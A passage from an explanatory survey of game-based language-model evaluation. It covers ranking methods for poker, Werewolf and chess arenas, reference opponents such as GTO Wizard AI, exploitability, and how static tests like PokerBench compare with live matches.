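The order of the models stays the same here only because of the assumption of equal winnings, and Grok 4 probably won more than its share from GPT-5 mini. It beat GPT-5 mini in 90 percent of their matches, the most one-sided pairing, yet it had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues conclude that large margins in a few favourable pairings produced its high score. If Grok 4 won at least 86 bb/100 more from GPT-5 mini than Claude Opus 4.5 did, removing GPT-5 mini from the pool would put Grok 4 behind Opus. Anyone could calculate the exact figures from the published hands.

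Grok 4's third place is still valid, because beating weak opponents by a wide margin is a real poker skill and one that the prompt calls for. But the score measures success against these nine opponents, so the separate pairings are a better guide to how Grok 4 would do against strong players. The confidence intervals don't help with this, because they show only how much the scores might change if the same ten models played other hands.

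If Claude Opus 4.6 joined the ten models in the table and played each of them equally often, its winnings of 31.88 bb/100 would come from them, lowering their scores by an average of about 3 bb/100.

*Poker Arena* has a similar imbalance. Five of its seven models lost a total of 19,435 chips, and Kimi K2 lost 12,558 of those, or 65 percent. Kimi's influence is harder to remove there, because all seven models sat at one table and its bets and folds affected what the others did. In a round-robin of two-player matches, an organiser can delete one model's matches and recalculate the ranking, but the other models at a shared table would have to play again without it.

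Bradley-Terry ratings are less distorted by a weak model. If the formula fits, adding another weak opponent provides little information about the stronger models and doesn't systematically change the gaps between their ratings. If it doesn't fit, because some models are especially good at beating weak players, those models gain rating points each time a weak one joins. Organisers could test for this by leaving out each model in turn, recalculating the ranking, and treating a model's rank as insecure if it moves several places when one opponent is removed.

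### Cycles

Sometimes no order fits the results. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in 60 percent of their matches. Any leaderboard that puts one of them first is misleading. Each model wins half its matches overall, so Bradley-Terry gives all three the same rating and predicts 50 percent for every pairing, which is wrong by 10 percentage points each time.

Poker could easily produce such a cycle, since a style that works against one opponent may fail against another. GPT-5 mini, which finished last in chips by a wide margin, won 65 percent of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro and 55 percent against Gemini 3 Flash. One likely reason is that GPT-5 mini raised 98 percent of the time when it had the small blind, while Gemini 3 Pro folded 44 percent of its big blinds to a raise. GPT-5 mini lost to the other seven models, so if Gemini 3 Pro beat any of those seven, the poker results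 contain a cycle. The same is true for Gemini 3 Flash, although GPT-5 mini's 55 percent against it could be luck. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues report looking for cycles only in Werewolf.

Luck alone can also create cycles. When three equal models play each other, two of the eight possible combinations of winners are cycles, so a cycle appears a quarter of the time. Eight equal models form 56 groups of three, so they produce 14 cycles on average.

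In the Werewolf test, eight models played 31,472 games. For every pair of models, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues counted the games that each model won and the other lost, then drew an arrow from the model with more of these wins to the other. The arrows contained no cycle.

They also checked how many games this result required. Across 1,000 bootstrap samples, each as large as the full set, they found an average of 0.047 cycles. With only 1,000 games per sample, the average rose to 2.048, so the cycles in the small samples were mostly noise. If a smaller arena shows a cycle or two, more games are needed before concluding that its models have styles that beat each other in a circle.

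Different ranking methods tend to agree when there are no cycles. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ranked the eight models by Elo rating and by two methods from voting theory, Copeland scores and Ranked Pairs, and all three gave the same order. A Copeland score is the number of rivals a model beats, with a tie worth half. Ranked Pairs builds an order from the individual pairings, starting with the biggest margins.

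### Games with three or more players

In a three-player game, a player who can't win may still decide who does. Suppose Cara, Ann and Ben are playing UNO, in that order, and the face-up card is red. Ann and Ben each have one card left, and both cards are red. Cara has eight cards, including a red 5 and a red Skip. If she plays the 5, Ann wins on the next turn. If she plays the Skip, Ann loses her turn and Ben wins. Ann and Ben may have played equally well, but the result depends on Cara's choice.

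Over many games, the help that models get from other players should even out, unless those players consistently help one model more than another. That could happen when the pool is small or a model always sits next to the same opponent.

Vals AI used TrueSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games, when it extended its poker benchmark to 17 models and 20,000 hands at tables of ten. TrueSkill treats the order in which players finish as a chain of comparisons between neighbours, and counts finishing ahead of another player as evidence of being better. GPT-5.2 had the highest rating, 1131.8, and also came first in Game Arena's two-player matches, which suggests its lead doesn't depend on the format.

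Teams make it harder to give credit to the right model. In Werewolf, everyone on the winning side gets the same result, whether they found the werewolves or nearly lost the game for their team. The roles are also unequal. Even under the balanced rules, the village won 56.7 percent of the test games, so a model that is often a villager will win more than an equally good one that is often a werewolf. Assigning roles at random largely evens this out over 31,472 games, but it doesn't separate a player's contribution from its teammates'.

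Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues looked for that contribution in the models' behaviour, with little success. Players in important roles, such as the Seer, survived about half the time whichever model played them. All the models identified other players' roles with about 65 percent precision, and nearly all of them voted successfully. Good play can also lower these scores, since a Seer may help the team by getting killed at the right moment, and a player who has worked out who the werewolves are may vote with the crowd to avoid attention.

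They then compared pairs of teammates. Eight models form 28 pairs, but nearly half of the possible comparisons between two pairs never occurred in the data, and the results were too close to rank the pairs.

A third approach worked better. For every team that included model *a*, they compared its win rate with that of the same team with model *b* in its place, and averaged the differences:

*S*(*a*, *b*) = average over teams *C* containing *a* of [*V*(*C*) − *V*(*C* with *b* in place of *a*)]

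Here *V* is a team's win rate. The paper treats a positive value as a gain from the replacement, but the formula as printed gives a positive value when the original team was better. Replacing any model with Gemini 3 Pro helped in every role. GPT-5 mini, Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning were generally weak teammates. For the two Claude models, the result depended partly on the role.

### Game-theoretic evaluation

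Game Arena's official Werewolf ranking uses a method from Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They designed it for sites such as Chatbot Arena, where the voters also supply the questions. An Elo rating averages over the questions people send, so many similar questions can change the ranking.

Liu and colleagues demonstrated this with 17 models and 500 questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the answers and ranked itself first. They then added copies of the questions on which it did worst. With 250 copies, it had fallen well down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first in the new ranking even with 500. They warn that a judge may favour its own answers, so its first place isn't good evidence of quality. This bias hardly matters here, because the experiment tests whether copies change the order.

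Their idea is to treat the evaluation itself as a game, in which imaginary players choose what to compare. In Game Arena's version, the roles in Werewolf take the place of the questions:

1. Calculate each model's win rate *v* in each role. Eight models and four roles give 32 win rates.
2. Imagine three players. Two of them each choose a model, A and B, and the third chooses a role.
3. Player A's payoff is *v*(A, role) − *v*(B, role), and player B's is the same number with the opposite sign. The role player's payoff is the size of the gap, whichever model is ahead.
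4. Allow for luck in the win rates. Instead of the raw rates, use the probability that A is really better than B in that role, which moves towards one half when the rates are uncertain.
5. Find a correlated equilibrium. This is a set of probabilities for all the combinations of A, B and role, such that no player who sees their own part of the combination would do better by choosing something else. There may be many, so take the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads the probabilities most evenly.
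6. A model's rating is its average payoff against the opponents and roles that come up in this equilibrium.
7. Repeat everything on random resamples of the games to get a confidence interval.

Suppose one model wins 62 percent of its games as the Seer and 50 percent as a werewolf, while another wins 56 and 49 percent. The role player scores the gap between the two models' win rates, which is 6 points for choosing the Seer and 1 for choosing the werewolf, so the Seer gets more weight. An ordinary average would give the most weight to the plain villagers, who fill four of the eight seats, even if every model plays them about equally well.

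Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues chose a correlated equilibrium because a Nash equilibrium, in which the players choose independently, might put all the weight on one role and make the ratings depend on luck in that role. But their version may have lost the protection against copies, because the usual entropy counts every option separately. The most even spread over two options gives each a half, but if the second option is copied, the first gets a third and the two copies get two thirds together. Liu and colleagues therefore invented a kind of entropy that treats copies as one option, and found that their rankings were unstable without it.

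The description of Game Arena's method mentions only maximum entropy. According to *Deviation Ratings* (2025), earlier equilibrium-based ratings for games with more than two players don't guarantee protection against copies either. The four roles are fixed, so nobody can copy them, but the pool contains two Gemini, two Claude and two Grok models, which may play alike.

The next table compares the game-theoretic ratings with the Elo ratings that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues fitted to pairs of models in the same games. The 151-point Elo gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 mini means that Gemini won about 70 percent of the games in which one of them won and the other lost.

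| Model | Elo | 95% interval | Game-theoretic rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 151 | 144 to 160 | 0.10% | −0.01 to 0.21 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 124 | 116 to 132 | −0.36% | −0.67 to −0.05 |
| GPT-5.2 | 122 | 115 to 130 | −1.12% | −1.72 to −0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 110 | 103 to 119 | −1.31% | −1.98 to −0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96 | 89 to 105 | −3.67% | −4.33 to −3.01 |
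| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 50 | 43 to 59 | −5.23% | −6.05 to −4.41 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 33 to 48 | −5.28% | −6.17 to −4.39 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0 | | −6.78% | −7.93 to −5.63 |

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues report that the game-theoretic method has narrower intervals than Elo and separates the models better. Their comparison uses a version of Elo for teams, and the figures in the table don't support the claim for the pairwise version. In each ranking, the intervals separate three of the seven neighbouring pairs. Only Elo separates GPT-5 mini from Grok 4, and only the game-theoretic ratings separate the two Claude models.

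The Elo and game-theoretic scales have different units, so a fair comparison divides the width of each interval by the gap between the first and last model on the same scale. The Elo intervals are all about 10 percent of that gap. The game-theoretic intervals range from 3 percent for Gemini 3 Pro to 33 percent for GPT-5 mini, and they are narrower than the Elo intervals only for the top two models.

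The top model's narrow interval may come partly from the rating method. The imaginary players have good reason to choose the strongest model, so Gemini 3 Pro probably plays against itself in much of the equilibrium, and a model's payoff against itself is always zero. That would also explain why its rating is close to zero and all the others are negative.

The game-theoretic method does have the advantage of splitting a rating by role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, for example, did worse as the Seer, who must persuade the village without attracting the werewolves' attention.

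## Fixed opponents as a yardstick

A ranking built from matches between models shows who beats whom, but not how well any of them plays. If all ten of Game Arena's poker models improved equally, their scores against one another would hardly change. Plomecka and colleagues make ratings from different months comparable by holding the average rating of the unchanged older models steady when they add new ones to their leaderboard. But each rating still measures a model only relative to other language models.

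A reference opponent is a fixed player that every model faces, which gives the scale an outside anchor. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues anchored their chess ratings this way, but not their poker ranking. For chess, they matched their models against several strength settings of Stockfish, a leading chess program, and converted the results to a public rating scale for such programs. They caution that the conversion is less reliable for models outside the range of those settings.

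### Random players, simple rules and search

A random player is the simplest reference opponent. Playing against it shows whether a model can play the game at all, but once a model wins nearly every time, its win rate can barely rise. Zhang and colleagues therefore added three programs of increasing strength to their arena of ten strategy board games. One moved at random, one followed simple rules, and one used a form of Monte Carlo tree search that guesses at hidden information.

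A player's score is the share of opponents it finishes ahead of, counting ties as half, so an average player gets 50 percent. Each program played six three-player matches of each game against two language-model entrants. The researchers used the same shuffles, opponents and seats for all three programs.

| Player | Average over ten games | Lowest and highest game |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.8% | 0% and 8.3% |
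| Simple rules | 10.0% | 0% and 50.0% |
| Search | 44.6% | 0% and 83.3% |
| Weakest language-model entrant | 16.0% | 0% and 41.7% |
| Strongest language-model entrant | 75.6% | 54.2% and 87.5% |

The random player's score is equivalent to one win in 120 comparisons, so every entrant can clearly play most of these games. The search program is a more useful reference because its average falls between those of the seventh and eighth of the 12 entrants. This comparison is rough, since the entrants faced a different mix of opponents than the program did.

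The search program's strength also varied widely by game. It scored 83.3 percent in Brass: Birmingham and 0 percent in Wingspan, so beating it means much more in the first game than in the second. With six matches per game, one match can move a score by 17 points, but luck alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

### The GTO Wizard Benchmark

Poker has a much stronger reference opponent. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, a Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. If the players swap positions every hand, someone who plays an equilibrium strategy perfectly can't lose on average, whatever their opponent does. The opponent's best possible average score is therefore zero, and their average loss measures their errors.

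Provost and colleagues work for GTO Wizard, a company that sells poker study tools, and the opponent they use is the company's program, GTO Wizard AI, which approximates equilibrium play and calculates its strategy during the hand. In 2022 it beat Slumbot, the winner of the last Annual Computer Poker Competition, by 19.4 bb/100 over 150,000 hands. For comparison, strong professionals win about 5 bb/100 in their usual games.

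Each language model played 5,000 hands in the March 2026 test, and four simple programs also played. AIVAT corrects the scores for luck. The paper's summary table gives margins of one standard error for some players and about two for others, so the 95% margins here come from the detailed results.

| Player | bb/100 | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −16.0 | ±6.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | −17.8 | ±7.3 |
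| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | ±8.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −22.3 | ±10.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.1 | ±7.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −41.4 | ±12.4 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −60.0 | ±15.1 |
| Always folds | −64.6 | ±3.4 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | ±25.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −189.7 | ±29.9 |
| Always checks or calls | −241.0 | ±26.2 |
| Random | −284.9 | ±29.6 |
| Always bets everything | −380.6 | ±4.3 |

Every model lost. The top four are too close to separate, but the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.3, which OpenAI released less than three years apart, is far larger than the margins. GPT-4 would have done better by folding every hand. (The folding player loses a little less than the 75 bb/100 calculated earlier, presumably because GTO Wizard AI sometimes folds its own small blind.)

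The luck correction changes the result for two models. In raw chips, GPT-5.4 finished its 5,000 hands 29 bb/100 ahead of the program and Claude Opus 4.6 finished 21 bb/100 ahead, so both appeared to have beaten it.

Some of the errors had little to do with strategy. GPT-5.3 misread about 2 percent of its hands, mistaking suited cards for unsuited ones or the reverse, and Provost and colleagues saw the same mistake in every language model they tested. They think these misreadings explain some, but not all, of the gap to GTO Wizard AI.

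The card notation in the prompt may partly explain the suit errors. The harness writes the queen of diamonds and nine of spades as "Qd9s", while poker players write "Q9s" for a queen and nine of the same suit. In all five suit errors that the paper prints, the second card is a spade. If the models are confusing the two meanings of "s", spelling out the suits would remove many of these errors.

GTO Wizard built the opponent, ran the tests, calculates the luck correction and publishes the ranking. It has a commercial interest in its program looking unbeatable, and it also supplied the evidence for the program's strength, the Slumbot match. The opponent is not completely fixed, either. The company plans to keep improving it, and its *AI Poker Leaderboard* has a column for the program's version. A model that scores −15 against a newer version may be better than one that scored −15 in March.

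The best later score with an ordinary prompt is −13.2, which Li and colleagues measured for GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. That is within the margin of error of GPT-5.3's −16.0. In June 2026, GTO Wizard was still advertising on its leaderboard that no major language model had won.

### A different order against a stronger opponent

Three models played both in this test and in Game Arena's round-robin, and they finished in a different order.

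| Model | Against nine other language models (bb/100) | Against GTO Wizard AI (bb/100) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | +27.1 | −60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 | −22.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15.2 | −30.1 |

Grok 4 came third of ten against its peers, but against GTO Wizard AI it did about as well as a player who always folds. Gemini 3 Pro lost to its peers, but it lost only half as much as Grok 4 did to GTO Wizard AI. The 30-point gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 is well outside the margin of error, while the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 isn't.

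A reversal like this can happen without either model changing its play. Suppose a player bluffs 10 chips into a pot of 10 with a hopeless hand. If the opponent folds with probability *f*, the bluff earns on average

10*f* − 10(1 − *f*) = 20*f* − 10

A player who bluffs earns an average of 4 chips against a timid opponent who folds 70 percent of the time, but loses an average of 2 against one who folds 40 percent of the time. A cautious player who gives up the hand earns nothing against either. The bluffer therefore looks better than the cautious player in a pool of timid opponents, and worse in a pool of opponents who fold less often.

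Grok 4's results fit this pattern, since it reraised often and won large amounts in a few Game Arena pairings. An equilibrium player makes few errors to profit from, so a model's score against it reflects almost entirely how much the model loses through its own errors. Gemini 3 Pro folded often, which loses small amounts to aggressive opponents but avoids large pots against a better player.

The two tests also differ in other ways, any of which may have contributed:

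| | Game Arena | GTO Wizard Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at the start of a hand | 100 big blinds | 200 big blinds |
| Earlier hands the model can read | Up to 99, with both players' cards | None |
| Aim in the prompt | Play balanced poker, but exploit weaknesses | Maximise expected value against a named near-equilibrium program |
| Description of the hand | Text in the style of online poker records | Data fields, including the legal actions and bet limits |
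| Explanation required | Reasoning that uses poker concepts | One or two sentences |
| Reasoning setting | Each company's default | High for Grok 4, unstated for the other two |

The deeper stacks probably hurt an aggressive player most, because a misjudged pot can cost twice as much. Grok 4 also had no history to learn its opponent's habits from. Too little reasoning is a less likely cause, because its reasoning setting was high. Organisers could separate these effects by entering GTO Wizard AI in Game Arena as an eleventh player, with the same stacks and prompt as the others.

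### Trained programs as opponents

Other studies suggest that beating weak players and resisting strong ones are partly separate skills. In an honours thesis at NYU Shanghai, Li (2026) built a poker system that mixes near-equilibrium play with attempts to exploit the opponent. It didn't beat Slumbot, but one version won much more from opponents with clear weaknesses than Slumbot did.

Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, tested eight language models against several kinds of poker program. Three of the programs (NFSP, DQN and DMC) learned from the results of games. CFR+ repeatedly adjusts its strategy towards actions that would have done better, a process that converges on an equilibrium. CFR+ is practical for Leduc Hold'em, but for limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the bet sizes, the researchers used an approximate version called DeepCFR.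 Each pairing played 100 games, using 50 shuffles played from both seats.

| Model | Leduc, against DQN (chips) | Leduc, against CFR+ (chips) | Limit hold'em, against DQN (chips) | Limit hold'em, against DeepCFR (chips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | +60.5 | −24 | 0 | −205 |
| GPT-4o | +53 | −8 | −45.5 | −167 |
| o4-mini | +20 | −8 | +111 | −117 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −18 | −25 | −53.5 | −57.5 |
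| Qwen2.5-3B | −161 | −114 | −232.5 | −323.5 |

All eight models lost to CFR+ and DeepCFR, and they lost to DMC in both games. Some of the larger ones beat NFSP or DQN. Dai and colleagues conclude that large models can exploit imperfect opponents but can't approximate equilibrium play. The losses to DMC suggest that large models can exploit only some imperfect opponents. The individual results are also uncertain. If a typical Leduc game moves four chips, luck can shift a 100-game total by about 80 chips either way, so an 8-chip loss doesn't show that a model is weaker than its opponent. The models tested are also old by now.

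A 100-hand test in no-limit hold'em is almost worthless as a measure of skill without a luck correction, even against a strong opponent. *Implicit Strategic Optimization* reports such tests against Slumbot, in which Qwen3-4B, a small model, won 1.5 big blinds per hand and GPT-5 lost 0.7. Those results would be +154 and −73 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100). Given the spread of results that Burch and colleagues measured for heads-up poker, luck can move a 100-hand result by about 255 bb/100 in either direction.

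In *ALPHA-KITTEN*, Ananda Kumar (2026) trained programs to play two-player Exploding Kittens, in which a player who draws the Exploding Kitten without holding a Defuse card loses. Ananda Kumar evaluated the programs over far more games, 1.33 million, and matched them against two open-weight language models, Qwen3-30B and Gemma 4 31B. The models got the same information as the programs, in plain text, with the same list of allowed moves.

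Qwen lost 8.5 games for every one it won, and Gemma lost 6.5. The interface wasn't the cause, since the software could read every reply and only 21 of Gemma's 135,319 moves were illegal. Part of the explanation is that both models, when attacked, rarely passed the attack back with two extra turns, which Ananda Kumar calls the strongest move in the game. The trained programs did so in 31.9 percent of their attacks, Qwen in 0.6 percent and Gemma in 3.7 percent, even though the prompt stated the rule. A match between the two language models might not have revealed this shared weakness.

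Programs trained against both fixed outside opponents and copies of themselves were the hardest to beat for a random player, a rule-based player and both language models. But in a playoff among 20 trained programs, they finished 17.7th on average. Ananda Kumar also ran a round-robin of 50 programs, in which the one that won the most games was only eighth by the number of opponents beaten. An organiser who picked a reference opponent for its record against weak players could end up with one that strong players beat easily.

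### Costly errors and frequency errors

Even a near-perfect opponent fails to punish some kinds of bad play. Provost and colleagues use rock-paper-scissors to explain the difference between two types of poker mistake. An expected value (EV) mistake is an action that loses money against a perfect opponent. A frequency error is an action that belongs in good play but that the player chooses too often or too rarely.

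In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to choose at random, playing each move a third of the time. Against an opponent who does this, every move wins, loses and ties equally often, so no move does worse than another. Adding a fourth move, feather, which loses to the other three, makes it possible to play badly against this opponent. In the next table, a win scores +1 and a loss −1. The last column shows the result against an opponent who knows the player's habits and makes the best reply.

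| Player's strategy | Average against the equilibrium player | Average against the best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper and scissors a third each | 0 | 0 |
| Rock half the time, paper and scissors a quarter each | 0 | −0.25 |
| Always rock | 0 | −1 |
| Feather 10%, the other three 30% each | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The number in the last column, without its minus sign, is the strategy's exploitability. A test against the equilibrium player would rank the feather player last and the other three equal. But a player who always chooses rock loses every game to an opponent who notices the pattern, and its average loss is ten times what the feather player loses to an opponent who exploits it.

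The same thing happens in poker. In the hand used earlier to explain AIVAT, a program holds either a flush or a failed flush after the last card, each player has 50 chips in the pot, and the program can bet 100. Because it bluffs at the right rate, it wins 25 chips on average whether the model always calls or always folds. An opponent who knew that the model always folds would bet every time and win 50. An opponent who knew that it always calls would bet only the flushes, winning 150 half the time and losing 50 the other half, for the same average of 50. Either opponent would win 25 more chips per hand than the program does. GTO Wizard AI doesn't win these extra chips because it doesn't adjust to its opponent.

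Provost and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark measures only errors that lose chips. They suspect the models would be easy to exploit, because the models vary their play much less than GTO Wizard AI does. When GPT-5.3 faces a raise before the flop, for example, it reraises with only the very best hands and calls with nearly all the rest. An opponent who noticed could fold to almost every reraise. The researchers want to add an opponent that adapts, but they haven't measured how exploitable the models are.

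### How to measure exploitability

Exploitability is measurable in small games. In Leduc Hold'em, an organiser could ask a model for its move 50 times in each of the 936 information sets, about 47,000 queries in total, and estimate how often it chooses each action. A program can then calculate the best response exactly. No-limit hold'em is far too large for this, with a game tree of more than 10^164 positions, so evaluators rank strong players by the hands they play, as Li, Chen and Huang point out. An adaptive opponent would still help, because its average winnings are a lower bound on the model's exploitability.

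Models in Game Arena can try to exploit each other's predictable play because they can read earlier hands, including both players' cards. Predictability therefore hurts a model's results only if its rivals notice it and respond well.

In *Game-theoretic reasoning scales in general and with test-time compute*, the blogger weyxie objects that it isn't very difficult to do reasonably well against a near-equilibrium program. To test models more directly, weyxie built simplified poker situations that start after the last card is dealt, and measured the models' losses against both equilibrium play and a best reply. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 all did badly without extended reasoning. With it, Sonnet and Opus came close to equilibrium play, while Haiku still did badly. This is a quick informal note with no figures, but it suggests that the stronger models can avoid predictable play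 when a situation is small enough to work out. Whether they do so in a full game of poker is still unknown.

### PokerSkill's claim of expert-level play

This gap in the measurements matters for the strongest claim about language models and poker, the expert-level play that Li and colleagues claim in their paper's title. They gave models written guidance from experienced players and a shortened list of options. GPT-5.5 with the guidance lost 5.7 bb/100 to GTO Wizard AI, less than any other player in these tests. The 95% interval for its win rate runs from about −9.8 to −1.6, so the model still loses.

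The claim rests mainly on a comparison with Slumbot, the 2018 champion, which lost to the same opponent by 19.4 bb/100. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is indirect. By the same standard, their written rules, which lost by 13.2 bb/100 without a language model, would also be better than Slumbot.

The rules might be stronger than Slumbot, since Provost and colleagues say that Slumbot's simplified view of the game leaves it open to exploitation. But the rules may also be making few serious errors while playing very predictably, and GTO Wizard AI doesn't exploit predictable play. A direct match against Slumbot would test the comparison, and a match against an opponent that adapts would be a harder test of the claim of expert play.

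The guidance also closely matches the benchmark's format, since its tables for play before the flop are for two players with 200 big blinds each. Some of that advice would be wrong in Game Arena, where the stacks are half as deep. No human expert played in the experiment. The figure of 5 bb/100 for strong professionals is their win rate against ordinary opponents and doesn't measure how much they would lose to GTO Wizard AI.

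## What arenas add to static tests, and what they give up

Playing 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI is a slow way to measure how well a model plays poker. A solver, a program that calculates near-equilibrium play, can work out the best action in a single position. A researcher could therefore show a model thousands of separate positions and count how often it picks that action. This kind of static benchmark already exists for poker, so we can compare the two kinds of test on the same game.

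### PokerBench

Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built *POKERBENCH* from 11,000 positions in six-player no-limit hold'em, 1,000 before the flop and 10,000 after it. They took the pre-flop answers from GTO Wizard's strategies and calculated the rest with another solver. To keep the test small, they left out hands with more than two raises before the flop. They sorted flops into 11 types and drew equally from each. They also kept only positions in which the solver takes one action more than half the time, because good players vary their play in many positions, which then have no single right answer.

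The test's answers are balanced so that folding, checking, calling and betting are each correct equally often. Otherwise, a model that always folded would have scored close to 90 percent.

| Model | Right action | Right action and right bet size |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.5% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 49.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 40.0% | 26.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, after training on 110,000 similar positions | 80.6% | 78.3% |

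The researchers wanted a quick substitute for long matches, so they checked whether a higher score meant better results in play. They saved the small Llama model at three stages of its training, when it scored 58.6, 66.0 and 78.3 percent on the stricter measure. Each pair of versions played 50,000 two-player hands. The best version beat the middle one by 24.8 bb/100 and the weakest by 50.9, and the middle one beat the weakest by 35.0. Luck can move a result of that length by about 11 bb/100, so the order is reliable. But all three versions were the same model, trained on the same answers.

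The fully trained Llama then played GPT-4, which had scored 25 points lower, and GPT-4 won by 22.2 bb/100. Luck can change the result of a 1,000-hand match like this one by about 80 bb/100, so the win doesn't show that GPT-4 is the better player. Zhuang and colleagues also treat the margin as unreliable.

The hand records are more informative. Solvers seldom make a "donk bet", a bet into the opponent who raised before the flop, so the training positions contained few examples and the trained Llama played badly against it. GPT-4 made this bet in 15 of the 60 hands where it had the chance, and won all 15. Even if the bet normally won three times in four, 15 straight wins would happen only about once in 75 tries.

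Zhuang and colleagues explain the result with rock-paper-scissors. Suppose one player always chooses rock, and the other chooses rock half the time and scissors half the time. The second player is closer to the ideal equal mix but can never win a round. PokerBench measures how close a model's play is to equilibrium, and a match measures whether the model beats a particular opponent, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

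### Errors that carry forward

Qin and colleagues built UNO Arena on the premise that a mistake in a game, unlike a wrong answer in a question set, affects the turns that follow. Evidence is needed to show whether this difference makes a model's answers to separate questions a poor guide to how it handles a whole game.

*Confident at the moment of action* (2026) compares tests on single positions with real play in a game with hidden information. One language-model player gave well-formed replies 89.3 percent of the time when shown single positions, but only 60.9 percent of the time in real games with the same prompt. A weaker player dropped from 53.6 to 12.4 percent. Because the size of the drop differed between the two players, a test on single positions could misjudge how far apart two models are as well as how reliable each one is. These figures don't measure how good the moves were.

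*InteractiveWorld* (2026) supports the same conclusion in a study of AI assistants. It took 120 tasks in which an assistant has to respond to events as they happen and turned each into a question about recorded images. Eight models scored higher on the static versions than on the live ones. Models could also solve many tasks in only one of the two forms, so static results were a poor guide to which tasks a model could do live.

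GPT-5.3's misreading of suits in poker partly shows how one mistake can affect later decisions. Provost and colleagues found that the model mostly misreads suits before the flop, when it receives its cards, and then carries the mistake through the hand. The same mistake would spoil one answer in PokerBench, but in a match it can affect four rounds of betting, with more chips at stake in each.

The best evidence that this matters for rankings comes from *GENSTRAT* (2026), which tested models on 50 computer-generated games and measured how much the best action in each game depends on how the deal unfolds. The gap between the top models and the weakest was 1.89 chips per game larger in the third of games where this dependence was strongest than in the third where it was weakest.

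Organisers could measure the effect by taking positions from a model's own arena games, showing each one to the model again without the history, and having a solver grade both moves. If the moves made during the games were worse, the difference would show how much handling a whole game weakens the model's decisions. The published Game Arena hands would be enough for a first attempt, although a mistake in poker affects later decisions only until the end of the hand.

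### Opponents who leave the script

A live opponent can steer the game into positions that the question writers left out, as GPT-4's donk bets show. Provost and colleagues criticise PokerBench because its hand-picked situations don't cover the full range of poker.

Evidence is weak so far for arena builders' claim that matches also test whether a model can read an opponent and adapt. Game Arena's poker scores don't separate a model that adapts from one that starts strong, and the memory experiment in *Poker Arena* found no significant effect. *GENSTRAT* found that the gap between strong and weak models shrank in games where the best action depends more on the opponent, and concluded that reasoning about the opponent doesn't yet help. Its matches used single deals, which give a player little time to learn an opponent's habits, so longer matches might produce a different result.

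### Difficulty that rises with the field

As models improve, they approach the maximum score on a fixed question set, while an arena gets harder because the opponents improve too. *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (2025) compared four families of models and found that interactive language games separated them more than question sets did. Larger models reliably scored higher on the questions but not always in the games. Noise also widens the gaps between models, though, and a wider spread is useful only if it reflects ability.

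When the opponents in an arena improve over time, its rankings don't show how much models have progressed. GPT-4 and GPT-5.3 finished about 120 bb/100 apart against GTO Wizard AI, but each might have come near the top of a round-robin against the other models of its time.

Games can saturate too. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) points out that in a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, every equilibrium gives the same average result. Once all the models play close to equilibrium, none can beat another, and the game no longer ranks them. The paper suggests using games in which the players' interests partly coincide, because these can have many equilibria with very different results. Heads-up hold'em is still far from this point, since GPT-5.5 with an ordinary prompt loses 13 bb/100 to GTO Wizard AI. Small games such as Kuhn poker will reach it much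 sooner.

Matches also have the advantage of not needing an answer key. PokerBench depends on solvers for its answers. *GENSTRAT* solved 27 of its 50 games and had ten models play against the exact equilibrium. The hardest games, where the models differed most, were too large to solve, so only head-to-head matches could rank the models on them.

### What a model can memorise

A static test's eleven thousand questions and answers can easily end up in training data. But heads-up hold'em has about 2.8 trillion combinations of two private hands and five shared cards, even before counting the different ways to bet, so a model can't memorise the hands.

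A model can still memorise strategy. Texas hold'em has only 169 kinds of starting hand if suits count only as the same or different, and a chart can list what to do with each. PokerBench includes 560,000 solved positions for training. Human players study such material too, so using it isn't cheating, but part of an arena score then reflects study instead of reasoning during play.

Chess is more exposed because every game starts from the same position. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues noticed that all their models favoured the Sicilian Defence opening, and they ran a second competition in which each game started from one of 20 popular openings, with each side's first move already played.

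| Model | Rating, standard start | Rating, varied openings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 | 1253 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1297 | 1263 |
| o3 | 1009 | 934 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | 889 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | 739 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 632 | 635 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | 484 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | 252 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | 228 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 | 102 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | 0 |

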